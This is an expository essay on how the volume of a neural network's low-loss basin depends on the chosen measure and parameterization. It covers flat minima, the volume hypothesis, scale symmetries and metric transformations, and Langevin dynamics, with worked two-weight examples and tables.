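# How the volume of a neural network basin depends on the measure and the parameterization

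## Basins, volumes and the measures that define them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The same network can recognize handwriting or produce noise, depending on its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates from a few examples at a time which direction lowers the loss and takes a small step that way. Each setting of a network's n weights is a point in an n-dimensional weight space, and the loss forms a landscape over that space. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss.

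Large networks have many minima with almost no training loss, but some of them generalize poorly, meaning they do badly on data they were not trained on. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, once in the ordinary way and once with a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded wrong answers on extra images. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on new images the first was right 97.1% of the time and the second 28.2%. Ordinary training reliably finds networks that generalize well, and researchers still disagree about why. One popular explanation is that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones, so even a nearly random search tends to find them. Comparing their sizes requires a rule for measuring volume, and different rules can give different answers.

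### Flat minima

The idea that a basin's size matters predates modern deep learning. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a training algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their longer account, *Flat Minima* (1997), explains that weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, where small changes in the weights greatly increase the network's error. A weight that tolerates errors ten times larger needs about 3.3 fewer binary digits. By the principle of minimum description length, which favors the model that allows the shortest total description of the data, the flat network is simpler and should generalize better.

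To get a quantity that a computer could optimize, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber put a box around the weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes and as long as possible without changing the outputs too much. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the box's volume is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. They compared ten networks trained to enlarge this box with ten ordinary ones on a very small, noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error. The ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and the networks trained to enlarge the box ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. But the algorithm also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger region and how much from the smaller network.

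Later work mostly replaced the box with the low-loss region, or basin, which is the connected set of weights around a minimum where the loss is below a stated cutoff. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.1 and acknowledged that they chose this definition because the volume is easy to compute. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) points out that the computation covers only a star domain, the part of a region that straight lines from an anchor point can reach without leaving it. A winding region can therefore be much larger than its estimate. "Basin" also has an older meaning, the set of all weights from which training leads to a given minimum, and this set can include weights with very high loss.

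### The volume hypothesis

Huang and colleagues argued in 2019 that a random search is more likely to land in a wide basin than a narrow one, and that this could account for the good behaviour of SGD. In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues named this idea the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It holds that neural networks may tend toward good solutions because the basins of those solutions take up more of weight space than the others. They illustrated it with a deliberately crude procedure, Guess and Check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network fits the training data. The chance that one draw succeeds equals the fraction of that cube's volume in which the network fits the data.

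Others have since stated the hypothesis in ways that do not quite agree:

- Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong version, in which training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior (a starting distribution, the prior, reweighted toward low loss). They think it is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker one, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of the neighbourhood around it.
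- *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) takes volume to be the size of a region with sufficiently low training loss, and tests the hypothesis by asking whether the minima that gradient descent finds are larger than the alternatives.
- Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, look only at weights with zero training error and ask how much of that set also does well on new data. Their networks have N weights that can each be only +1 or −1, so volume becomes a count among 2^N possible networks.

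Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume can serve as a basic explanation. They call it "either tautological or ill-defined" in that role, because whether a solution generalizes depends on later data and is not a property of the training set. Their objection concerns what counts as a "good" solution. Defining volume is a separate problem, which Huang and colleagues had already raised at the end of their paper when they asked for the correct definition in a space where rescaling the weights can leave the network unchanged. Experimental evidence on the hypothesis is mixed.

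### What a measure is

A measure is a rule that assigns a size to regions of a space. Sizes are never negative, the empty region has size zero, and the size of several separate pieces together is the sum of their sizes. Length and area are measures. So is a probability distribution, in which the whole space has size one. Most measures of practical interest have a density m(w), a weight given to each point, and the size of a region A is then the integral of m over A:

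size of A = ∫_A m(w) dw

Ordinary volume, or Lebesgue volume, is the case where the density m(w) equals 1 everywhere. Saying that a basin has a large volume therefore assumes a uniform measure in a particular set of coordinates, usually the weights as the software stores them.

The coordinates matter because a change of coordinates stretches some parts of the space more than others. If new coordinates u are a smooth one-to-one function of the old coordinates w, then

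volume of A in u = ∫_A |det J(w)| dw

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of u with respect to w. The absolute value of its determinant, the Jacobian determinant, is the factor by which the change stretches volume at a point. A small region around w has its volume multiplied by that factor.

A network with one weight shows how volume depends on the parameterization. Suppose the network is y = w·x with w positive, and we compare the set of networks with slope between 0.8 and 1.2 to the set with slope between 2.8 and 3.2. In the coordinate w, both sets have length 0.4. We could instead store the square of the slope, u = w², or its natural logarithm, v = ln w. Switching from w to u stretches lengths near w by a factor of 2w, and switching to v stretches them by 1/w, so the two sets no longer have equal lengths in either coordinate.

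| Coordinate | Length of slopes 0.8 to 1.2 | Length of slopes 2.8 to 3.2 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| u = w² | 0.80 | 2.40 | 3 |
| v = ln w | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

All three people are comparing the same two sets of functions, but they disagree about which set is bigger. The disagreement comes from changes of variable that multiply lengths by different factors in different places. A change such as u = 10w would not have caused it, because it multiplies every length by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged.

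If a probability distribution over networks is fixed in advance, changing coordinates does not change the probability of any set of networks. Suppose w follows some distribution and u = w² is computed for each draw. The resulting distribution of u, called the pushforward, gives the first set of networks the same probability as before, because the new density accounts for the stretching factor. Disagreement arises here only when each person declares their own coordinate to be the uniform one. In deep networks, it can arise even without new coordinates. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) argues that the symmetries of a common type of network let one make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the function.

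### Why volumes come as logarithms and ratios

A ball of radius r in n dimensions has volume ω_n·r^n, where ω_n is the volume of the ball with radius one. If a basin's radius varies with direction, its volume is ω_n times the average of r^n over all directions. Because the radius is raised to the power n, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. One of the networks that Huang and colleagues trained has 269,722 weights. If one basin of such a network is 1% wider than another in every direction, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.01^269,722, or about 10^1,166. On the house-number task, they found that the basins around good minima exceeded those around bad ones in volume by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 269,722 weights, a 9% difference in width would produce a gap of that size.

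Absolute volumes are also hard to work with. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where the predictions stay nearly the same. They put it at one in 10 to the power 360 million. Such figures are difficult to compare directly, so researchers take logarithms, which turn a ratio of volumes into a difference. The negative base-2 logarithm of a probability is the number of bits needed to specify the region, the same quantity that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted to keep small.

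Another advantage of ratios is that they don't depend on the units. Halving the unit for every weight multiplies each volume by 2^n but doesn't change the ratio of any two volumes. The constant ω_n also cancels.

Volume estimates can be unreliable because an average of r^n depends almost entirely on the few directions in which the basin extends farthest, and a random sample of directions nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose warn that the plain sampling method gives an estimate that is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too low. Huang and colleagues used that method with 3,000 directions. The gap they found between good and bad minima may well be real, but we can learn little from its size. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling the flat directions more often, using a change of coordinates with determinant one, which leaves the volume unchanged.

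### The quadratic approximation

Close to a minimum w*, a smooth loss looks like a bowl. If δ is the displacement from the minimum, the loss rises by about ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions. Moving a distance r in the i-th direction raises the loss by ½·λᵢ·r², which reaches a cutoff c at r = √(2c/λᵢ). The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with these radii, and multiplying them together gives

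volume ≈ ω_n · (2c)^(n/2) / √det H

since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. With two weights, curvatures of 1 and 4, and a cutoff of 0.02, the radii are 0.2 and 0.1 and the area is about 0.063. The volume grows as the cutoff to the power n/2 and shrinks as the square root of the determinant grows.

The determinant is easy to confuse with the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which takes much less computation to estimate. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an online primer on the formula, criticizes most published measures of flatness for in effect tracking the trace. Curvatures of 1 and 1 have the same trace as curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01, but the second pair gives a basin with about seven times the volume.

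A worse problem is that the determinant is usually zero in deep networks, because some directions have no curvature, so the formula gives an infinite volume. A reader of the primer suggested deleting the flat directions and applying the formula to the rest. The reply was that a flat direction is infinitely long, and deleting it amounts to replacing infinity with a length of one, which is arbitrary and depends on the units. The primer instead adds a constant to every eigenvalue, set by the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the spread of the initial weights. This makes the volume finite, but it does so by favoring weights near the initial distribution, which changes the measure. When there are flat directions, the exponent n/2 may not hold either. The general exponent is called the local learning coefficient.

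### A network with two weights

The network y = w1·w2·x is small enough to work out by hand and has flat directions, as large networks do. Its weights affect the output only through their product, the slope w1·w2. Let x have mean zero and variance one, let the target be s·x, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The loss is then ½·(w1·w2 − s)², and the weights with loss at most 0.02 are exactly those whose slope lies within 0.2 of s.

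We compare two regions of weight space, one where the slope is within 0.2 of 1 and one where it is within 0.2 of 3. This comparison can show how each measure divides weight space between two functions, but it cannot test the volume hypothesis because no single data set of this kind fits both.

Each region is a band around a hyperbola and has two mirror-image pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The volume includes both, but they are the same size, so leaving one out of every region would not change the ratio between volumes. The hyperbola for slope 1 is 1.41 from the origin at its closest point, where its band is about 0.28 wide. The hyperbola for slope 3 is 2.45 from the origin at its closest point, where its band is about 0.16 wide. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1) keeps the slope at 1. This is a scale symmetry, a change of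 weights that leaves the function the same. The Hessian at (1, 1) therefore has a zero eigenvalue (the other is 2), so the quadratic formula gives an infinite volume.

The slope-1 band has infinite area. Its positive piece has area 0.4·ln 10, about 0.92, between w1 = 1 and w1 = 10, and the same area over each further factor of 10. The slope-3 band has the same area over each of these intervals, so its total is also infinite. The ratio of the two totals is undefined unless one restricts the space or changes the measure.

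There are four candidate measures of volume. Uniform volume is Lebesgue volume in the trained coordinates, cut off at some boundary where it would otherwise be infinite. Prior mass is the probability that weights drawn from a fixed distribution, usually the initialization distribution, fall in the region. Jeffreys volume integrates the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix over the region. This matrix describes how fast the model's predicted distribution changes as the weights change. Function probability is the total prior mass of all the weights, wherever they lie, that implement a given function exactly or within a stated tolerance.

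## How changing the parameterization changes a volume

"Reparameterization" can mean either of two operations that affect volume differently. One is a scale symmetry, which moves between points in the same weight space, such as from weights (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) in the network y = w1·w2·x. The other is a change of coordinates, which describes the same point with different numbers, such as ln w1 and ln w2 instead of w1 and w2.

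*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes symmetries from changes of coordinates by the number of weight spaces involved. A symmetry T maps one weight space to itself and preserves its loss function L, so L(T(θ)) = L(θ) for all weights θ. A change of coordinates φ maps the weight space to a second one, with new coordinates ψ = φ(θ) and its own loss function, L(φ⁻¹(ψ)).

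Recent papers still don't separate symmetries from changes of coordinates. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes symmetries of the architecture as a way to re-parameterize a network. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) applies the same term to any smooth map that preserves the function, and gives a rescaling of two layers as its example. A symmetry maps one region of parameter space to another that contains the same functions, and the two regions may differ in volume under the same measure. A change of coordinates describes the same region differently, which changes which measure is uniform.

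### Moving along a scale symmetry

The best-known argument about symmetries comes from Dinh and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Multiplying the input of such a unit by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. In a network with one hidden layer, we can therefore multiply all the first-layer weights θ1 by a and divide all the second-layer weights θ2 by a:

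T_a(θ1, θ2) = (a·θ1, θ2/a)

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's n1 weights by a > 0 and dividing the next layer's n2 weights by a leaves the output unchanged for every input. This map stretches n1 directions by a and shrinks n2 directions by a, so its Jacobian determinant is a^(n1 − n2).

The two layers rarely have the same number of weights. A small classifier with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has n1 = 78,400 and n2 = 1,000, not counting biases. Setting a = 1.01 turns a small ball around the weights into an ellipsoid that is 1% longer in 78,400 directions and about 1% shorter in the other 1,000. This multiplies the volume by 1.01^77,400, or about 10^334, although every network in the ellipsoid computes exactly the same function as its counterpart in the ball.

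Rescaling also changes the volume of a star domain. T_a is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines, and it doesn't change the loss. It therefore maps the star domain around the original weights onto the one around the rescaled weights, multiplying the volume by a^(n1 − n2). In our image classifier, a = 1.35 would change the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues reported a gap of about that size between good and bad minima, though in a larger network.

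In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko give an example where rescaling does not change the volume. They show that, for the network with two weights, the star domain has the same area wherever it is anchored in the valley w1·w2 = 1. For slopes between 0.8 and 1.2, the area is about 0.68 whether the anchor is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The area stays the same because each layer has one weight, so the Jacobian determinant of the rescaling is a^(1 − 1) = 1. Fan, Sandlund and Ko suggest that basin volume may be more robust to rescaling than other measures of flatness, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in general.

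In their experiments on real networks, Fan and colleagues scale each random step by the norms of the weights it perturbs, which is a standard precaution. If a layer's weights double, the steps in that layer double too, so the measured radii don't change under T_a and the factor cancels. However, the result is no longer Lebesgue volume, because lengths are now measured in different units at each minimum.

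### Why the low-loss region is infinite

Dinh and colleagues use the same map to prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every non-trivial minimum has infinite volume. "Non-trivial" excludes minima where all the weights of one layer are zero, because the network's output is then constant.

1. Around the minimum, draw a cube with sides of length 2r, small enough that it lies inside the low-loss region and contains no point where θ1 is zero. Its volume is v = (2r)^(n1 + n2).
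2. Apply T_a to the cube for every positive a. The images all have low loss, because T_a does not change the loss. They also form one connected region, because a can vary continuously away from 1.
3. If n1 and n2 differ, the image has volume v·a^(n1 − n2). This grows without limit as a goes to infinity (when n1 is larger) or to zero (when n2 is larger), so the region has infinite volume.
4. If n1 and n2 are equal, every image has volume v. Let m be the largest absolute value among the first-layer weights, and take a = 2(m + r)/(m − r). This moves the cube completely clear of its old position. Repeating the move gives an endless row of separate cubes, each of volume v, and the total is again infinite.

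The slope-1 band of the two-weight network also has infinite area for the reason given in step 4, even though that network has no ReLU. Around (1, 1), a square with r = 0.09 lies inside the band and has area 0.0324. The formula gives a ≈ 2.4, so the copies sit at w1 ≈ 1, 2.4, 5.7, 13.7 and so on. Each copy is wider and flatter than the one before but has the same area. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, cites (x1·x2 − 1)², which is twice our loss for slope 1, as the loss of the simplest neural network whose low-loss regions have infinite volume.

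The theorem applies to both good and bad minima, so total Lebesgue volume cannot rank them. Much of this volume lies where one layer's weights are very large and the other's are nearly zero, far from any weights an ordinary initialization would draw. That is a reason to cut off the region, but the theorem does not determine where.

Curvature fails in the opposite way, because a symmetry can make any minimum look arbitrarily sharp. T_a multiplies the second derivatives within the first layer by 1/a² and those within the second by a². In the two-weight network, the nonzero curvature at a minimum is w1² + w2², which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Considering all the curvatures together and allowing a few large ones doesn't solve the problem, because Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can push nearly all the nonzero curvatures above any chosen bound at once. There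 are at most as many exceptions as weights in the smallest layer, which has 1,000 in our image classifier.

### Changing to other coordinates

Dinh and colleagues treat changes of coordinates separately, in a shorter part of the paper. Let g convert new coordinates η into the old weights, θ = g(η), so that the loss in the new coordinates is L(g(η)). Differentiating twice gives two terms. One of them contains the gradient of L, which is zero at a minimum, so there the new Hessian is

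H_η = (∇g)ᵀ H (∇g)

where ∇g is the matrix of derivatives of g. With a single weight, the curvature is multiplied by the square of g′. Since g is ours to choose, we can choose it to be steep at one minimum and shallow at another.

Their one-dimensional illustration starts from a loss curve whose minima all have roughly the same curvature, and redraws it in the coordinate

η = (|θ − θ̂|² + b)^k · (θ − θ̂)

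for a chosen point θ̂, with b ≥ 0 and k > −1/2. Suppose θ̂ is one of the minima, k = −1/4 and b = 0.01. Near θ̂ the new coordinate stretches lengths by a factor of 3.2, so the curvature of that minimum falls tenfold. At a second minimum two units away, it multiplies lengths by 0.35, and the curvature there rises about eightfold. Two minima that were equally flat now differ in curvature by a factor of 80 and in width by a factor of 9. Setting k = +1/4 makes the first minimum the sharp one instead.

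In higher dimensions, the paper uses a map that changes only the inside of a ball around one minimum, expanding the inner part and compressing the shell around it. With 79,400 weights, expanding the inner part by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 10^343. Applying such a map to one minimum at a time can put any finite number of minima in any order of flatness.

Nobody trains networks in coordinates like these, so a reader could dismiss them as contrived. Weight normalization is harder to dismiss, because Salimans and Kingma proposed it in 2016 as a practical way to speed up training. It writes a weight vector w as

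w = s·v/‖v‖

where the number s sets the length and the vector v sets only the direction. Any positive multiple of v gives the same w, and no other layer has to shrink to compensate. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum again has infinite volume, and that every minimum has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as one likes.

We can remove the redundancy by keeping only the length of w and its direction, much like polar coordinates. The change of coordinates is then one-to-one (apart from w = 0), but its Jacobian determinant still varies. If w has d components, a small region where w has length about s has a volume in the new coordinates proportional to its ordinary volume divided by s^(d − 1). For a hidden unit with 784 inputs, doubling the length of w divides the ratio of new volume to ordinary volume by 2^783, or about 10^236. A uniform measure in these coordinates therefore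 heavily favors small weights.

### When a change of coordinates can alter a ranking

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual summary that one architecture can represent the same input–output mapping with arbitrarily different flatness, so flatness alone is a doubtful predictor of generalization. For volumes, this summary omits the condition that a change of coordinates can change which of two regions is larger only if the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant varies from place to place. If that value is the same everywhere, as with u = 10w in the one-weight network, the ratio of any two volumes is unchanged. This is true of every linear change of coordinates, including new units for a layer and rotations of the axes, and of some nonlinear ones, such as replacing w2 with w2 + w1².

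The map T_a can serve as a symmetry or as a change of coordinates, so the two are easy to confuse. As a symmetry with a = 1.01, it maps one ball in our image classifier's weight space to another region with 10^334 times the volume. As a change of coordinates, it replaces θ1 and θ2 with 1.01·θ1 and θ2/1.01. This multiplies the volume of every region by 10^334, so the ratio between any two basins' volumes stays the same.

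The two-weight network makes the difference visible. Take the positive pieces of the slope-1 and slope-3 bands, cut off at w1 = 1 and w1 = 10 so that the areas are finite, and measure the same two regions in four sets of coordinates:

| Coordinates | Jacobian determinant | Area, slopes 0.8 to 1.2 | Area, slopes 2.8 to 3.2 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
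| 10·w1, w2 | 10 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 1 |
| w1², w2² | 4·w1·w2 | 3.68 | 11.05 | 3 |
| ln w1, ln w2 | 1/(w1·w2) | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The trace of the Hessian is less robust than volume to rescaling a weight. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 4 and 1 along the two weight axes, and another has 1 and 3. The traces are 5 and 4, so the first minimum looks sharper. If we store the first weight in units half as large, its curvature at each minimum is divided by four, and the traces become 2 and 3.25, which reverses the ranking. The determinants go from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0.75, so their ratio does not change.

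Some published examples of the dependence on coordinates are weaker than they seem. Kristiadi and colleagues trained the same image classifier with SGD and with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The SGD network had the lower Hessian trace (1,531.8 against 1,929.8) and the smaller gap between training and test accuracy (5.2 against 7.2 percentage points). Halving the SGD network's coordinates raised its trace to 6,143.7, well above Adam's, and doubling them lowered it to 383.6. Kristiadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlation between sharpness and generalization is hard to study. But they rescaled only the SGD network, and halving the Adam network's coordinates as well would raise its trace to about 7,700 and restore the original ranking.

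A constant Jacobian determinant guarantees that the ratio of two volumes stays the same only if the regions themselves stay the same. A nonlinear change of coordinates bends straight lines, so the star domain computed in the new coordinates is generally a different set of networks. The ratio of two star domains' volumes can therefore change even when the determinant is constant.

### Carrying the metric along

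Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the whole problem comes from leaving something out of the calculation. Any notion of volume in weight space presupposes a metric, a positive-definite matrix G(θ) at each point that gives a small step δ the squared length δᵀGδ. The volume of a region A is then

volume of A = ∫_A √det G(θ) dθ

In ordinary practice G is the identity matrix, so the square root equals one, the formula reduces to Lebesgue volume, and people forget that the metric is there. When they change coordinates, they go on using the identity, which is now a different metric. With J again the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates, the correct rule is

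G_new = J⁻ᵀ G J⁻¹

Under this rule, √det G is divided by |det J|, which cancels the stretching, so a region has the same volume in all coordinates. This holds for any initial metric.

Transforming the metric along with the coordinate resolves the disagreement over the one-weight network y = w·x. In the coordinate u = w², the slopes between 0.8 and 1.2 run from u = 0.64 to u = 1.44, an interval of length 0.80 under the identity metric in u. But the identity metric in w becomes 1/(4u) in u, and integrating its square root, 1/(2√u), over that interval gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, the same length as in w.

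Curvature needs the same correction. At a minimum the Hessian changes by the same rule as the metric, which alters its determinant. Kristiadi and colleagues replace it with the operator

E = G⁻¹H

which becomes J E J⁻¹ in the new coordinates and so keeps its determinant, trace and eigenvalues. Their worked example has d weights, a loss equal to the sum of their squares, and new coordinates ψ = 3θ. The determinant of the ordinary Hessian falls from 2^d to (2/9)^d, whereas the determinant of E remains 2^d. Because this works for any metric, they conclude that invariance alone is no reason to prefer the Fisher metric, which others had recommended for that property.

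Kristiadi and colleagues also show what happens when one ignores this rule in computing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over weights drawn from the prior. The marginal likelihood depends on a volume because it is higher when a larger share of the weights fits the data. The Laplace approximation treats the region around one trained network θ* as a Gaussian. They fitted a small network with one hidden layer to 150 noisy points from a sine curve, then computed the approximation in the ordinary weights and again under weight normalization, without transforming the metric to match.

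| Coordinates | Log marginal likelihood | Fit to the data | Remaining terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | −212.7 ± 3.4 | −143.4 | −69.3 ± 3.4 |
| Weight normalization | −227.1 ± 3.6 | −143.4 | −83.7 ± 3.6 |

The function is the same in both rows, so it fits the data equally well. The difference of 14.4 comes entirely from the remaining terms. If the logarithms are natural, this difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 million in probability.

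The formula printed in the paper has a sign error. The volume under the bump exp(−½·δᵀHδ) is (2π)^(d/2)/√det H, so the approximation should be

log Z ≈ log p(data | θ*) + log p(θ*) + (d/2)·log 2π − ½·log det H

with H the Hessian of the negative log posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues print the last two terms with the opposite signs. Two other papers confirm the standard version. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), which credits MacKay's 2003 textbook, writes the two terms together as −½·log det(H/2π). *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) writes them as (d/2)·log 2π + ½·log det Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the bump and hence the inverse of H. The error does not affect the argument for invariance, because a naive calculation changes with the coordinates under either sign. But the table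 doesn't reveal which signs the computation used, so we should be cautious about the size of the gap and even its direction.

Weight normalization is also an awkward test of the transformation rule, because the rule assumes a one-to-one change of coordinates and weight normalization adds parameters. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the Hessian's determinant and partly to these extra parameters. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* points out that the Laplace approximation penalizes extra parameters heavily even when the model is simple. The table has no third row with the corrected calculation, so only the algebra supports the claim that the gap disappears.

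### Which metric to start from

We can use the rule to carry a metric from one set of coordinates to another, but not to choose the metric we start from. If we choose the identity in w and carry it to u = w², the sets of slopes around 1 and around 3 have equal length in both coordinates. If we choose the identity in u and carry it back to w, the set around 3 is three times as long as the set around 1 in both. Each choice gives the same lengths in both coordinates, but the two choices disagree with each other. Kristiadi and colleagues allow any positive-definite matrix as a metric, and say they aim to guard existing methods against inconsistency rather than to propose a better measure of generalization. They suggest that the optimizer implies a metric, the identity for plain gradient descent and a different one for Adam, which makes the choice depend on how training moves through weight space.

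They also leave symmetries for future work. Suppose we start from the identity metric on the weights of our image classifier. The ball around the trained weights and its image under T_1.01 differ in volume by a factor of 10^334, and they differ by the same factor in any other coordinates if we transform the metric along with the weights. To give equivalent regions the same volume, we would need a measure that T_a leaves unchanged, but T_a changes the uniform measure on this network's weights.

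*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) handles the symmetries by treating all weight settings that give the same predictions as a single point, and measures curvature only in the remaining directions. In the two-weight network, each hyperbola becomes one point on a line of slopes, so the flat direction disappears. This also discards information about how many weight settings implement each function, which is what the volume hypothesis is about.

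Requiring a measure to be invariant under the symmetry doesn't determine which one to use either. In the two-weight network, T_a keeps the product w1·w2 fixed and has determinant one. All four Jacobian determinants in the table of areas are constant or depend only on that product, so T_a leaves the corresponding uniform measures unchanged. But these measures give ratios of 1, 1, 3 and 0.33 for the same two sets of networks.

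## The case for uniform volume in the coordinates that were trained

Lebesgue volume requires a choice of coordinates, and the best choice is the weights as the software stored them during training. Gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, so a network trained in different ones would have taken a different path and might have ended up somewhere else.

### What gradient descent assumes about distance

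Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the negative of the loss's partial derivative with respect to that weight. Textbooks describe this as a step in the steepest downhill direction, the one with the largest drop in loss per unit of distance. Which direction is steepest therefore depends on the metric used to measure distance. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains that the partial derivatives make up the gradient when distance is Euclidean, so that a change of 0.1 in one weight counts the same as a change of 0.1 in any other. Plain gradient descent thus already treats the weights as Euclidean coordinates, and Lebesgue volume is the volume that corresponds to Euclidean distance.

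The one-weight network y = w·x, with w > 0, shows that gradient descent moves through the same functions differently in different coordinates. Let the loss be ½·(w − s)², where s is the target slope. Gradient descent in w changes the slope at a rate proportional to −(w − s). If we store u = w² and run gradient descent on u, the slope changes at a rate proportional to −(w − s)/(4w²). At the same learning rate, the second run moves at a quarter of the speed of the first near slope 1 and at 1/36 of the speed near slope 3.

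*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) makes a similar point in reply to Dinh and colleagues, who showed that a change of coordinates can make any minimum look sharp or flat. It objects that they compared both versions of the network in one fixed space, when the flatness of each version should be measured in its own parameter space. This is a fair reply to artificial changes of coordinates that nobody trains in, but it doesn't help with scale symmetries, which connect different points of the same trained space.

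### Noise that samples in proportion to volume

The more formal argument for Lebesgue volume comes from Langevin dynamics, an idealized version of noisy training. The weights θ follow the gradient downhill while random noise of equal strength pushes them in every direction:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dB

Here B is Brownian motion (accumulated random jitter) and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. Suppose we run many copies of the network at once, with density p(θ) in weight space. The gradient carries the copies downhill, which makes a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones, which makes a flow of −T∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere when T∇p = −p∇L, and solving this gives

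p(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. The chance of finding a network in a region A is then the integral of exp(−L/T) over A with respect to Lebesgue volume in the coordinates where the noise acts.

Within a low-loss region the exponential hardly varies. With a loss cutoff of 0.02 and a temperature of 0.2, it stays between 0.90 and 1, so the region's probability is proportional to its Lebesgue volume to within about 10%. If the noise in the one-weight network instead had the same strength at every value of u = w², the same derivation would give a density uniform in u. At equal loss, slopes from 2.8 to 3.2 would then be three times as likely as slopes from 0.8 to 1.2, whereas noise in w makes them equally likely. In this setting, the right measure is therefore the one that is uniform in the coordinates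 that received the noise.

The argument does not quite need the noise to be equally strong in every direction. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the Gibbs distribution stays the same for noise with any fixed covariance matrix Σ, provided Σ also multiplies the gradient. This agrees with the rule for changes of coordinates, because a linear change of coordinates turns this process into ordinary Langevin dynamics and preserves ratios of volumes. The noise in real SGD varies with direction and position, so the argument covers real training only approximately.

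The other condition is that Z must be finite. Tsipory and colleagues ensure this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which also multiplies the density by a Gaussian centred on zero. Without a penalty of this kind, Z is infinite for the two-weight network y = w1·w2·x, and the argument fails.

### What happens without a boundary

Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues analyze Langevin dynamics on this network in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026). The valley of perfect solutions extends infinitely in both directions, so the weights drift along it without limit and never reach a stationary distribution.

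To find out whether the symmetry favors any slope, Portilheiro and colleagues describe each pair of weights by its slope w = w1·w2 and its position along the valley, a = ½·ln|w1/w2|. The Jacobian determinant of this change has absolute value one, so dw1 dw2 = dw da. Every slope therefore has the same density along its valley, which is infinitely long in a. A penalty of strength λ on half the sum of squared weights cuts off the far ends. As λ goes to zero, the total measure at every slope grows at the same rate, like the logarithm of 1/λ. After dividing out this growth, they find that the symmetry favors no slope over another. On this reading, the uniform measure gives a ratio of 1 between slope 1 and slope 3, as it did when we cut both bands off at w1 = 1 and w1 = 10.

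They also prove that unpenalized dynamics after a long time t behave like dynamics with a penalty of strength about 1/(2t). By their formula, convergence to the limit is slow. At a temperature of 0.2 and equal loss, slope 1 is about 40% more likely than slope 3 at t = 100 and still about 15% more likely at t = 10,000.

For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and no biases, Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function approaches one in the same limit, as the penalty disappears, even if other functions fit the data far better. They call this "heat death". It happens because a layer of negative weights can switch off everything after it, so that the output is zero for every input. Scaling up all the weights of such a "dead" network leaves it dead, so dead networks fill a fixed share of every ball around the origin. Scaling up any other network makes its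 output grow, and eventually its loss grows too. They simulated 512 runs of a small ReLU network with three hidden layers, and without a penalty the share of dead networks and the average loss both rose over time.

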